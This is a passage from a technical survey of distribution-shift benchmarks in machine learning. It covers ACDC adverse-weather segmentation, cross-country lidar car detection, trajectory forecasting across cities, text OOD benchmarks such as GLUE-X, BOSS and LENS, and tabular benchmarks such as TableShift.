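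On the portraits, a large convolutional network (which looks for local patterns anywhere in an image) scored 92.8% on the latest training period and decayed by 13.7 points. A small network without this structure scored 69.3% and decayed by only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit a period best degrade fastest. However, the convolutional network averaged 79% on later years, 17 points above the small one, so low decay alone is a poor reason to choose a model. The difference disappears only over long gaps between training and testing, when the accuracy of all models approaches the 50% expected from guessing.

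All the text models trained from scratch use word representations from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so a classifier with a 2005 cut-off has indirectly learnt from later text. This leak may be one reason why these models lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC on preprints.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, which compares the performance of medical language models across four time periods, using 250 hospital admissions from each period in MIMIC-IV. The benchmark sets no training cut-off, so a model's training data may already reflect medical practice from all four periods.

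### What repeated retraining achieves

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* evaluates a model that predicts which patients at a children's emergency department will be admitted. Without updates, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The static model's calibration worsened more than its AUC, with calibration error rising from 2.7 to 10.6 because the model increasingly underestimated admissions among high-risk patients. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly.

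Retraining a large language model from scratch takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. They compared these with a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. A single model updated every month matched that series on general web text with 2.6 times less computation, provided that half of each month's training text came from earlier months. Without this replay, the model forgot earlier data, and its regret on past months was 0.082 rather than 0.007.

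Replay does not always help, though. It improved predictions on mathematics questions, where old text remains valid, but worsened them on documentation for PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly.

Updating a model can also make it perform worse than leaving it unchanged. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps over time, each at a fixed place, whereas iWildCam tests models on cameras that were not in the training data. They divided each camera's photographs into intervals of at least 30 days, trained on all intervals so far and tested on the next one.

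The tests started with BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on images of many species. On the 20 cameras with detailed results, its accuracy averaged 75.8% without any training on local photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning on all photographs collected so far lowered the average to 53.2%, and accuracy fell at every camera. A camera may record only a few animals of some species in an interval, and the mix of species and the background change by the next.

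Jeon and colleagues then adjusted only a small part of the network and used a loss that gives more weight to rare species. The average rose to 82.2%, but the original model still did better on five of the 20 cameras. The researchers offer only preliminary answers about when an update is worthwhile.

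## Driving in other cities and in bad weather

Datasets for self-driving cars contain shifts in conditions, such as from a clear day to fog or darkness, and shifts in location, to another city or country. Some benchmarks combine the two. Developers need to know which kind of shift lowers performance, because they can record bad weather at home but not foreign traffic.

### ACDC: the same streets in bad and good weather

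*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a dataset for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. It contains 4,006 photographs taken in Switzerland, about 1,000 each in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. BDD100K, which WILDS left out after finding little loss in performance on a simpler task, has only 345 night photographs with pixel labels, and its labels for bad conditions contain severe errors.

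Every ACDC photograph has a clear-weather partner from almost the same viewpoint. Sakaridis and colleagues produced the pairs as follows:

1. Drive a route in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with only one of these conditions per recording, and keep the parts where it is intense.
2. Drive the same route on a clear day.
3. Match the GPS readings of the two drives as whole sequences, so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Matching each point to its nearest neighbour would work less well on routes with loops, where the nearest clear-weather image may come from another pass through the same junction.

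No place appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which have 1,600, 406 and 2,000 images.

An annotator first labels only the pixels whose class is beyond doubt in the bad-weather image, then uses the clear-weather partner image and the surrounding video to fill in missing labels and correct wrong ones. For example, a white patch at the roadside may turn out to be road. Pixels whose label changed in the second stage count as "invalid", meaning that their class could not be determined from the bad-weather image alone. Pixels that remain unclear get no label and don't affect the score. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average.

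### Scoring uncertainty

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the prediction and the label divided by the total area they cover. It is the same measure used for wheat heads, but computed on the pixels of each class. The mean over the 19 classes is the mIoU. Invalid pixels count too, so a model loses points for missing things that people couldn't see either.

Sakaridis and colleagues therefore add a score for models that also output a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At a given confidence threshold, the score of a class is

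$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives among pixels above the threshold. TI counts invalid pixels below the threshold, which raise the score, and FI counts valid pixels below it, which lower the score. AUIoU is the average score over thresholds from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image has 100 road pixels, 20 of them invalid, and a model labels the 80 valid ones correctly but mistakes the 20 invalid ones for pavement. Its IoU for road is 0.80. If its confidence on the invalid pixels is below the threshold, its UIoU is 1.00. If its confidence is also below the threshold on 10 of the valid pixels, its UIoU falls to 0.90.

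The confidence values that ordinary networks output did not improve the score. DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, scored 70.0% AUIoU with full confidence at every pixel, a setting that makes AUIoU equal to mIoU. It scored 67.8% with its own confidence values and 73.3% with the true invalid mask in their place. The mask helped most at night, where it raised the score from 59.2% to 67.1%.

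### How much the shift costs

HRNet, the best of four networks, reached 75.0% mIoU when trained and tested on ACDC and 80.4% when trained and tested on Cityscapes, a standard collection of clear-weather street scenes. Training and test conditions match in both cases, so the 5.4-point gap comes from ACDC being harder, perhaps partly because its training set is smaller, rather than from a distribution shift.

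The shift costs far more. These are the scores of the four networks on the ACDC test set:

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 |

Both columns use the same test images. An HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so a single model can handle both.

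HRNet is also an exception to accuracy on the line. DeepLabv2 scores 65.1% on Cityscapes, according to Sakaridis and colleagues, and HRNet scores 15 points higher. On ACDC, the Cityscapes-trained HRNet scores almost three points lower than DeepLabv2. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that networks as large as HRNet can overfit to Cityscapes.

Moving from Cityscapes to ACDC changes the streets and the camera as well as the weather. Even within ACDC, the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and on clear days. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) gives a comparison that comes closer to isolating the weather. It starts from REIN, a segmentation model built on a large pretrained network and already trained on Cityscapes, and trains it further on ACDC images. These are the mIoU scores on the validation set:

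| Further training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ACDC images only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| All ACDC conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

Training on images from the bad conditions added only 2 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 40 in the 2021 experiment. Either the stronger network or its training on images of Swiss streets from this camera removed most of the drop in performance, but the two studies don't show which. Scores at night remain about 17 points below those in clear weather even after training on night images, so darkness probably makes the task itself harder.

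Night also stands out in other results. In 2021, DeepLabv3+ models trained only on fog, rain or snow scored 38% to 46% at night, while the model trained only on night images scored 50% to 59% on the other three conditions. *LiDSeg* (2026) proposes a faster type of network, whose scores are still lowest at night (54.9% to 56.0%). In that paper, models trained on all conditions together beat models trained for a single condition, as they generally did in 2021.

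### Adapting to bad weather without labels

Researchers also try to adapt models trained on Cityscapes to bad weather, using unlabelled images. *ICM* (2026) describes the data for this task as 2,975 labelled Cityscapes training images and the ACDC training images without their labels.

Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight such methods on DeepLabv2. Six scored lower than the unadapted model, which reached 38.0%. The best, FDA, changes the low-frequency part of the labelled images, which carries overall colour and brightness, to resemble the target images. It reached 45.7%, compared with 47.1% from training on only 100 labelled ACDC images and 55.3% from training on all 1,600.

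MGCDA, which uses the pairs of bad-weather and clear images, scored higher than FDA, at 48.7%. But it started from RefineNet, which already scored 43.7%, so its gain was 5.0 points, compared with 7.7 for FDA.

Scores are much higher now. Without using ACDC labels, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9% on the ACDC test set and *Ultra* (2026) reports 73.0%, two points below the best supervised score of 2021. But both methods build on HRDA, a later and stronger segmentation method, so the 27-point rise since FDA doesn't measure progress in adaptation alone.

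### Car detectors from Germany in the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the second kind of shift in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* by training detectors on one of five datasets and testing them on the others. The detectors draw three-dimensional boxes around cars using measurements from a lidar, a laser scanner that records distances as a cloud of points.

| Dataset | Places | Main lidar | Conditions |
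|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 64 beams | Clear days |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | Two with 32 beams | Day and night |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 beams | Day, night, rain |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 40 or 64 beams | Clear days |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 64 beams | Day, night, rain |

A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box, now measured in volume, exceeds 0.7. The table gives average precision for cars within 70 metres, including partly hidden ones. The last column gives the score of a detector trained on the test dataset itself.

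| Trained on | Tested on | Unchanged | Size correction | Ten labelled scenes | Trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| KITTI | Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 67.7 |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 33.3 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 66.7 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 10.1 | 30.8 | 44.5 | 66.7 |
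| Lyft | KITTI | 33.9 | 58.9 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 12.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 66.7 |

Most of the loss comes from boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 0.4, the foreign detectors did about as well on KITTI as the local one, so they were finding the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, whereas Germany's was a 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. A lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the car's full size from the cars in its training data. Even a perfectly centred box that is 12% too small in every dimension has an overlap of 0.88³ = 0.68, which is below the 0.7 threshold and counts as a miss.

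The size correction needs only the average car dimensions at the new location. Wang and colleagues stretch or shrink the boxes in the original training data by the difference in average size, scale the lidar points inside them to fit, and train the detector further on the result. Adding the difference directly to the detector's predictions overcorrects, because the predicted sizes already shift slightly towards those of the new cars.

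This correction closes 60% to 72% of the gap for detectors trained on KITTI and 26% to 76% in the opposite direction, so car size is the largest single factor in several pairs but not in all. A sparse lidar also makes the test harder for any detector, wherever its training data come from. Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes, and even detectors trained on nuScenes reach only 20.5 on nuScenes.

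### Predicting where other vehicles will go

Motion forecasting predicts a vehicle's path from its recent movement and a map. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) combined Waymo's motion dataset with nuScenes and Argoverse 2 after removing differences in format. The datasets record 1, 2 or 5 seconds of history and space map points differently, and only Waymo supplies the size of each vehicle. *UniTraj* gave every model 2 seconds of history, the next 6 seconds to predict and the same map spacing.

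Each model proposes six paths. Its error is the distance in metres between the true final position and the nearest proposed endpoint, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to that path. MTR, one of the three models tested, had an error of 2.13 on Waymo when trained there and 7.38 when trained on nuScenes. The difference was small on nuScenes, where MTR had an error of 2.86 when trained there and 3.10 when trained on Waymo, probably because Waymo's data are larger and more varied. With equal samples of 30,000 paths per dataset, models trained on Waymo still transferred best. MTR trained on all three datasets ranked first on the public nuScenes leaderboard when submitted.

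Remaining differences in annotation could still explain part of these losses. Feng and colleagues therefore also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan, with 10,000 samples from each city and a smaller model:

| Trained in | Error in Pittsburgh | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

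The model trained in Singapore has the highest average error, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left. Traffic rules can't be the only cause, though, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore.

The city or country where data was recorded is also only a rough guide to the kind of traffic it contains. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained one network to summarize scenes from 24 datasets and used the summaries to measure the distance between datasets. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.81, over all 552 pairs, with how badly a model trained on one dataset did on another. Three German motorway datasets were close together, but a Chinese motorway dataset was grouped with two American ones. Some drone recordings of German junctions resembled recordings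 from cars in American cities.

The collection ranges from pedestrians to motorways, so part of the correlation probably reflects obvious contrasts. Average speed alone gives 0.62.

### ControlledShifts: making the shift by resplitting

A benchmark builder can avoid differences in sensors and labels by creating the shift within one dataset. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, do this with about 45,000 scenes from Waymo. One function describes each scene, and a second uses that description to decide which scenes to withhold for testing. They build three benchmarks:

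- **BackgroundAgents** withholds the 15% of scenes with the most road users that don't affect the car's decisions, then deletes these road users. Ideally, the predictions would not change.
- **EgoSafeShift** withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest score for safety relevance, such as those where other vehicles cross the car's path.
- **Environments** turns each road map into a graph, clusters the graphs and withholds the most distinct clusters, which are mostly long straight roads.

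Only the first alters the test scenes, so it is partly synthetic. A fourth split, made at random, serves as the reference.

Navarro and colleagues summarize robustness in two scores. For an error metric m, they divide a reference error by the model's error, once on the familiar scenes and once on the withheld ones, and take the geometric mean:

$$r = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{seen}}} \cdot \frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{\text{model}}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

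M is the set of five metrics, which include distance errors and the rate of predicted collisions. For quality, the reference is a naive model that ignores the map and other road users. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. Higher is better for both. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the scores are:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
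| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and the least accurate. Stability depends on the difficulty of the scenes as well as the shift. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's stability is 1.03, which suggests no loss, but its distance error rises by about 10% and its collision rate by 27% on the withheld scenes. Removing the dangerous scenes made the familiar ones easier than the random split, and the gain on those scenes cancels the loss on the withheld ones. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences may be due to chance.

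Controlled splits make the cause of a performance drop easier to identify, but their shifts seem milder than those between real cities. The error of the four trained models rose by 7% to 29% on the withheld scenes. In the nuPlan comparison, which uses the same error measure, a model from another city had an error 23% to 104% higher than the local model's. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first range comes from testing each model on two sets of scenes and the second from testing two models on the same scenes.

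ControlledShifts doesn't yet include a shift between cities, though Navarro and colleagues name one as a possible addition. A dataset that covers several cities, such as nuPlan, can be split by city without changing the annotation process, but road layout, local driving habits and traffic rules would still change together.

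## Text from other sources, users and prompts

Many text datasets don't record who wrote each sentence, where or when. WILDS can split its Amazon reviews by user and score CivilComments by the identity mentioned only because those datasets include that information. More often, researchers treat each dataset as one domain, training a model on one and testing it on another for the same task.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) distinguishes shifts of genre, such as from academic papers to online reviews, from shifts between subpopulations, such as reviews of American and Chinese restaurants. Broad training data doesn't solve the problem of genre shift. Large models trained on MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs cover ten genres, still generalize poorly to SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions.

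### From product reviews to tweets

Sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative, shows how these benchmarks work. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, trained T5-large, a language model with about 740 million parameters, on Amazon reviews and tested it on six other datasets. The seven datasets define sentiment differently, so the labels first had to match:

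1. For Amazon and Yelp, the researchers kept reviews with one, three or five stars, called them negative, neutral and positive, and dropped the rest.
2. SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, has a sentiment score between 0 and 1 for each sentence. They cut this range into five equal parts and kept the first, third and fifth.
3. SemEval (tweets) and DynaSent (sentences that people selected or wrote because models find them hard) already had three classes.
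4. DSC (product reviews) and IMDb (film reviews) have no neutral class, and the researchers left them that way.

They also measured how similar the datasets are, using a second language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity of two datasets is the cosine between the averages of their lists, times 100.

| Tested on | Classes | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
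| Amazon (ID) | 3 | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | 2 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| IMDb | 2 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 3 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| SST | 3 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | 3 | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | 3 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

The model did better on DSC and IMDb than on Amazon itself, probably because it only had to tell good reviews from bad ones there. On SemEval and DynaSent, random guessing would score about 33%.

Part of the drop on tweets may come from the labels. A customer who gives three stars often likes one thing about a product and dislikes another, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion. A model that learnt the first meaning of "neutral" will make mistakes on the second, however well it handles the language of tweets. This is a Y|X-shift, created partly by matching the two sets of labels. Similar mismatches occur in other tasks. For example, one dataset for finding names in text labels every legal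 entity "miscellaneous", although a model trained on Wikipedia might reasonably call a court an organization.

### GLUE-X: new test sets for eight tasks

GLUE is a standard collection of language-understanding tasks on which more than 20 models had beaten the human baseline by 2022. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 15 OOD test datasets. It evaluates 19 pretrained models after fine-tuning and two OpenAI models through prompts.

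All 19 fine-tuned models lost accuracy. The loss averaged 20% of the ID score and ranged from 16% for ELECTRA-large to 23% for GPT-2. These are the results for ELECTRA-large, the best model:

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | ID | OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| Acceptable grammar | CoLA | School exam sentences | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
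| Similarity of sentences | STS-B | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | Other MNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| Does a text answer a question? | QNLI | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Does one text imply another? | RTE | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| Paraphrase | QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
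| Average | | | 89.2 | 74.6 | 80.1 |

Grammar accounts for almost a third of the total drop. It is scored by a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Yang and colleagues built the test from multiple-choice questions in high-school English exams, counting right answers as acceptable and wrong ones as unacceptable. But a wrong answer can still form a grammatical sentence, and people scored only 59.0.

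The people in the last column received instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, as a model would, and then labelled 1,000 texts from each OOD dataset. Their average fell from 87.1 on the ID data to 80.1. This is about half of ELECTRA-large's drop of 14.6 points, so a good part of the model's drop may come from harder texts or different label definitions. (The human OOD average is 81.3 elsewhere in the paper, which uses other human scores for three tasks.)

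The type of model mattered more than its size. ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, scored 65.3 on the OOD tests, and the largest GPT-2, with 774 million, scored 66.5. For natural language inference, training only the last layer did worse than fine-tuning the whole network on both ID and OOD text. Yu and colleagues found the reverse on Office-Home's images.

### BOSS: shifts chosen to be hard

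Yuan and colleagues considered earlier text benchmarks too easy. Researchers often trained on SST and tested on IMDb, for example, although both contain film reviews and their similarity is 84.6. The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, with one ID and three OOD datasets each, which they chose as follows:

1. The ID dataset should be large and varied. Amazon beat Yelp because its reviews cover 29 kinds of product.
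2. Each source of text supplies at most one dataset, and OOD datasets should have low similarity to the ID data.
3. Among the remaining candidates from a source, the one on which the ID model loses most goes into the benchmark. This is one reason why SST represents film reviews instead of IMDb.

The drops are therefore large by design. Six of the 15 OOD datasets are also not natural shifts, since four contain examples made to fool models and GPT-3 generated the other two. The fine-tuned models lost an average of 38 points on these six and 33 on the other nine, so artificial text is not the main reason for the large drops.

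The table compares fine-tuned models (T5, or DeBERTa for names) with text-davinci-003, a much larger OpenAI model. The OpenAI model learned each task in context, from instructions and a few labelled ID examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The OOD scores are averages over three datasets.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | In context, ID | In context, OOD |
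|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Finding answers in a text | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |
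| Average | | | 88.4 | 53.5 | 73.0 | 60.9 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a small model is best when the test data resemble the training data, and that a large model with examples in its prompt is better on OOD data. The large model's advantage on OOD data holds for four of the five tasks and 9 of the 15 datasets.

The OOD datasets also seem to be harder for reasons unrelated to the shift. With instructions but no examples, text-davinci-003 averaged 69.9 on the five ID datasets and 56.0 on the OOD datasets. Nobody had tuned it on either group for this experiment, so the 14-point gap is a rough estimate of how much harder the OOD datasets are. By that estimate, the extra difficulty accounts for up to 14 of the 35 points that the fine-tuned models lost.

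The comparison in BOSS also mixes differences in learning method with differences in model size. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) controls for the model and the number of examples, with models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and finds that fine-tuning and in-context learning generalize about equally well. Some of the large model's lead in BOSS therefore probably comes from its size and pretraining.

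Accuracy on the line holds only partly in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of examples and the number of tuned parameters. On most pairs of datasets, OOD scores rose with ID scores along a straight line. From MNLI to ANLI, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose. They attribute this to models first learning shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share, and only later learning the task itself. From Civil Comments to AdvCivil, which adds typos and distracting sentences to the comments, OOD scores fell throughout as ID scores rose.

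### When the training text is unknown

Dividing data into ID and OOD requires knowing what the model was trained on. For T5 tuned on Amazon reviews, at least the tuning data are known. OpenAI had not published the training text of text-davinci-003, and most benchmark datasets have been on the web for years. Its training text may have included the test questions and answers, so a high score could reflect memorization.

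Yuan and colleagues therefore hold that the only certain shift for such a model is a shift in time, to data released after its training text was collected. Yang and colleagues caution readers about their OpenAI results for the same reason. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the more modest step of stating its assumption that its two OOD datasets are new to the models.

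Researchers have several substitutes, including newer text, such as the later headlines in Wild-Time, and old text in a new style. The safety-testing service described in *aiXamine* (2025) uses 9,592 sentences based on a standard sentiment dataset, altered by replacing words ("do" becomes "doth") or by paraphrasing whole sentences in another style. A model trained on web text has surely read some archaic English, so these sentences are unusual rather than new to it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists unfamiliar knowledge and mixed languages as challenges alongside style.

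A third approach ignores the pretraining text and defines the shift by the data used for fine-tuning, which the researchers control.

### LENS: prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took this approach with prompts that people had actually typed. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a million conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The users had agreed to share their data in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and first answer of 479,000 conversations classified as English, and built 192 pairs of ID and OOD data in three ways:

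- **Time (64 pairs).** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. The ID model trains on prompts up to one month and faces prompts from a later one.
- **User group (56 pairs).** They grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data, and each serves as training data for a test on every other.
- **Location (72 pairs).** The same procedure applies to nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

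Three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) were fine-tuned on each of the 27 ID datasets to reproduce the OpenAI answers, giving 81 models. Each is compared with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on the same number of prompts from the test conditions, excluding the test prompts themselves. Both answer 100 OOD prompts per pair, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the ID model loses.

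The main measure of shift in the prompts themselves was MAUVE, which compares the distributions of two sets of texts in a space of numerical representations. It is close to 1 if the sets are alike and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Shift | MAUVE | ID model loses | ID model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
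| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The 73% "performance drop" in the abstract is an average loss rate, not a drop in accuracy. If 16% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each lose about 42%, so a 44% loss rate is a small disadvantage.

Within each kind of shift, the loss rate was usually higher when the prompts differed more. For shifts over time, both the size of the shift and the loss rate grew with the gap between training and test months. California and Tokyo, whose prompts were unusually similar for two places (MAUVE 0.54), had a loss rate of 77%, compared with the usual 88%.

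Across the three kinds of shift, a larger difference in prompts does not always come with a higher loss rate. Prompts differ less between user groups than between months, but the loss rate is twice as high between user groups. The way the oracles are trained may explain this. The oracle for month 7 trains on all months up to 7, so most of its data are old too, and it has only a small advantage over a model trained on data up to month 3. In the other two comparisons, the oracle trains only on the test group. It may also have seen prompts by the same people who wrote the test prompts, and heavy users often reuse the same template.

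Even so, a win rate of 1% to 2% is surprisingly low for models tuned on thousands of varied prompts from the same service. The cause can't be that one group has better training answers overall, because every group serves as both training and test data, and the model tuned on the better answers would win in one of the two directions. Seegmiller and Preum give a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Without a comparison of two models tuned on separate random samples, it's hard to tell how much of the 87% is due to the shift.

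In a small manual check of 90 pairs of prompts, later prompts were longer and contained more formatting instructions. One prompt from Paris was in French, which the language filter had missed.

### Have larger models made these benchmarks easy?

Sentiment results support the view that large language models have narrowed the gap between familiar and new sources. In GLUE-X, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 95.9% on reviews from other sources and 95.8% on reviews from the original source. On BOSS, moving from a fine-tuned T5 or DeBERTa to text-davinci-003 with examples reduced the average gap between ID and OOD scores from 35 points to 12, but more of that reduction came from a lower ID score than from a higher OOD score.

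Other tasks were far from solved in 2023. Across all eight GLUE-X tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 78.4 to 66.9. Yang and colleagues describe this as slightly below ELECTRA-large, whose average they give as 69.7 in that comparison. However, the eight task scores listed beside that figure average 74.7, so the real difference is about 8 points. The comparison favours ELECTRA-large, which was trained on the full datasets, while gpt-3.5-turbo saw one example per label.

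According to Seegmiller and Preum, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that reading comprehension can fall by up to 70% when passages have changed naturally since the model's pretraining. In LENS itself, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model held up no better than the 7-billion one. Its loss rate was 45% over time and 89% between user groups, compared with 44% and 88% for the smaller model. However, each model competed only with an oracle of its own size, so the larger one could have given better answers throughout without lowering its loss rate.

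LENS shows that tuning on the right prompts remains an advantage as base models get larger, at least up to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't show whether GLUE-X and BOSS have become easy, because Seegmiller and Preum didn't run their models on those datasets. Current models would almost certainly score higher on both benchmarks, but the datasets are so old and public that nobody could be sure how much of the gain came from memorization.

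## Tables from other states, hospitals and years

A row in a table contains only the columns that somebody chose to record, and its label often depends on things outside them, whereas a reader can usually judge a product review from its text alone. Research on distribution shift has also focused less on tables than on images and text, as *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) points out, even though tables are the most common kind of data in practice.

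Several benchmarks use the American Community Survey of the US Census Bureau, which Frances Ding and colleagues turned into prediction tasks in 2021. Each row is one person. In the income task, the columns include age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and the label is whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. In other tasks, the label is whether the person has a job, has public health insurance, moved house in the past year or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. *ShapShift* (2026) treats every state in every year as its own distribution, which gives 255 distributions and 32,385 possible pairs for each task.

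### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 tasks with yes-or-no labels. Each task had to use a public, documented table of real data with at least 1,000 rows, and a split on which well-tuned models showed a significant gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The table gives this gap for the better of XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs that add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones.

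| Label | Source | Domains | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise answered correctly | ASSISTments tutoring program | School | 34.5 |
| Home equity loan repaid | Credit records | Borrower's estimated risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Census survey | Disability | 14.5 |
| Low rate of degree completion | College Scorecard | Type of college | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital | Intensive-care records | Insurance | 6.3 |
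| Sepsis within six hours | Hospital records | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Records of diabetic patients | Admission source | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in a child | Health examination survey | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Telephone health survey | Race | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Telephone health survey | Body-mass index | 4.4 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Intensive-care records | Insurance | 3.4 |
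| Voted for president | Election survey | Region | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | Census survey | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Census survey | Education | 1.3 |
| Income above 56,000 dollars | Census survey | Region | 1.3 |

Many of the splits imitate a biased survey. The insurance task, for example, trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with disabilities, as if the survey had missed the second group. Four of the tasks use clinical records, but no task holds out a hospital or a year. Wild-Time, by contrast, splits its patient records by year.

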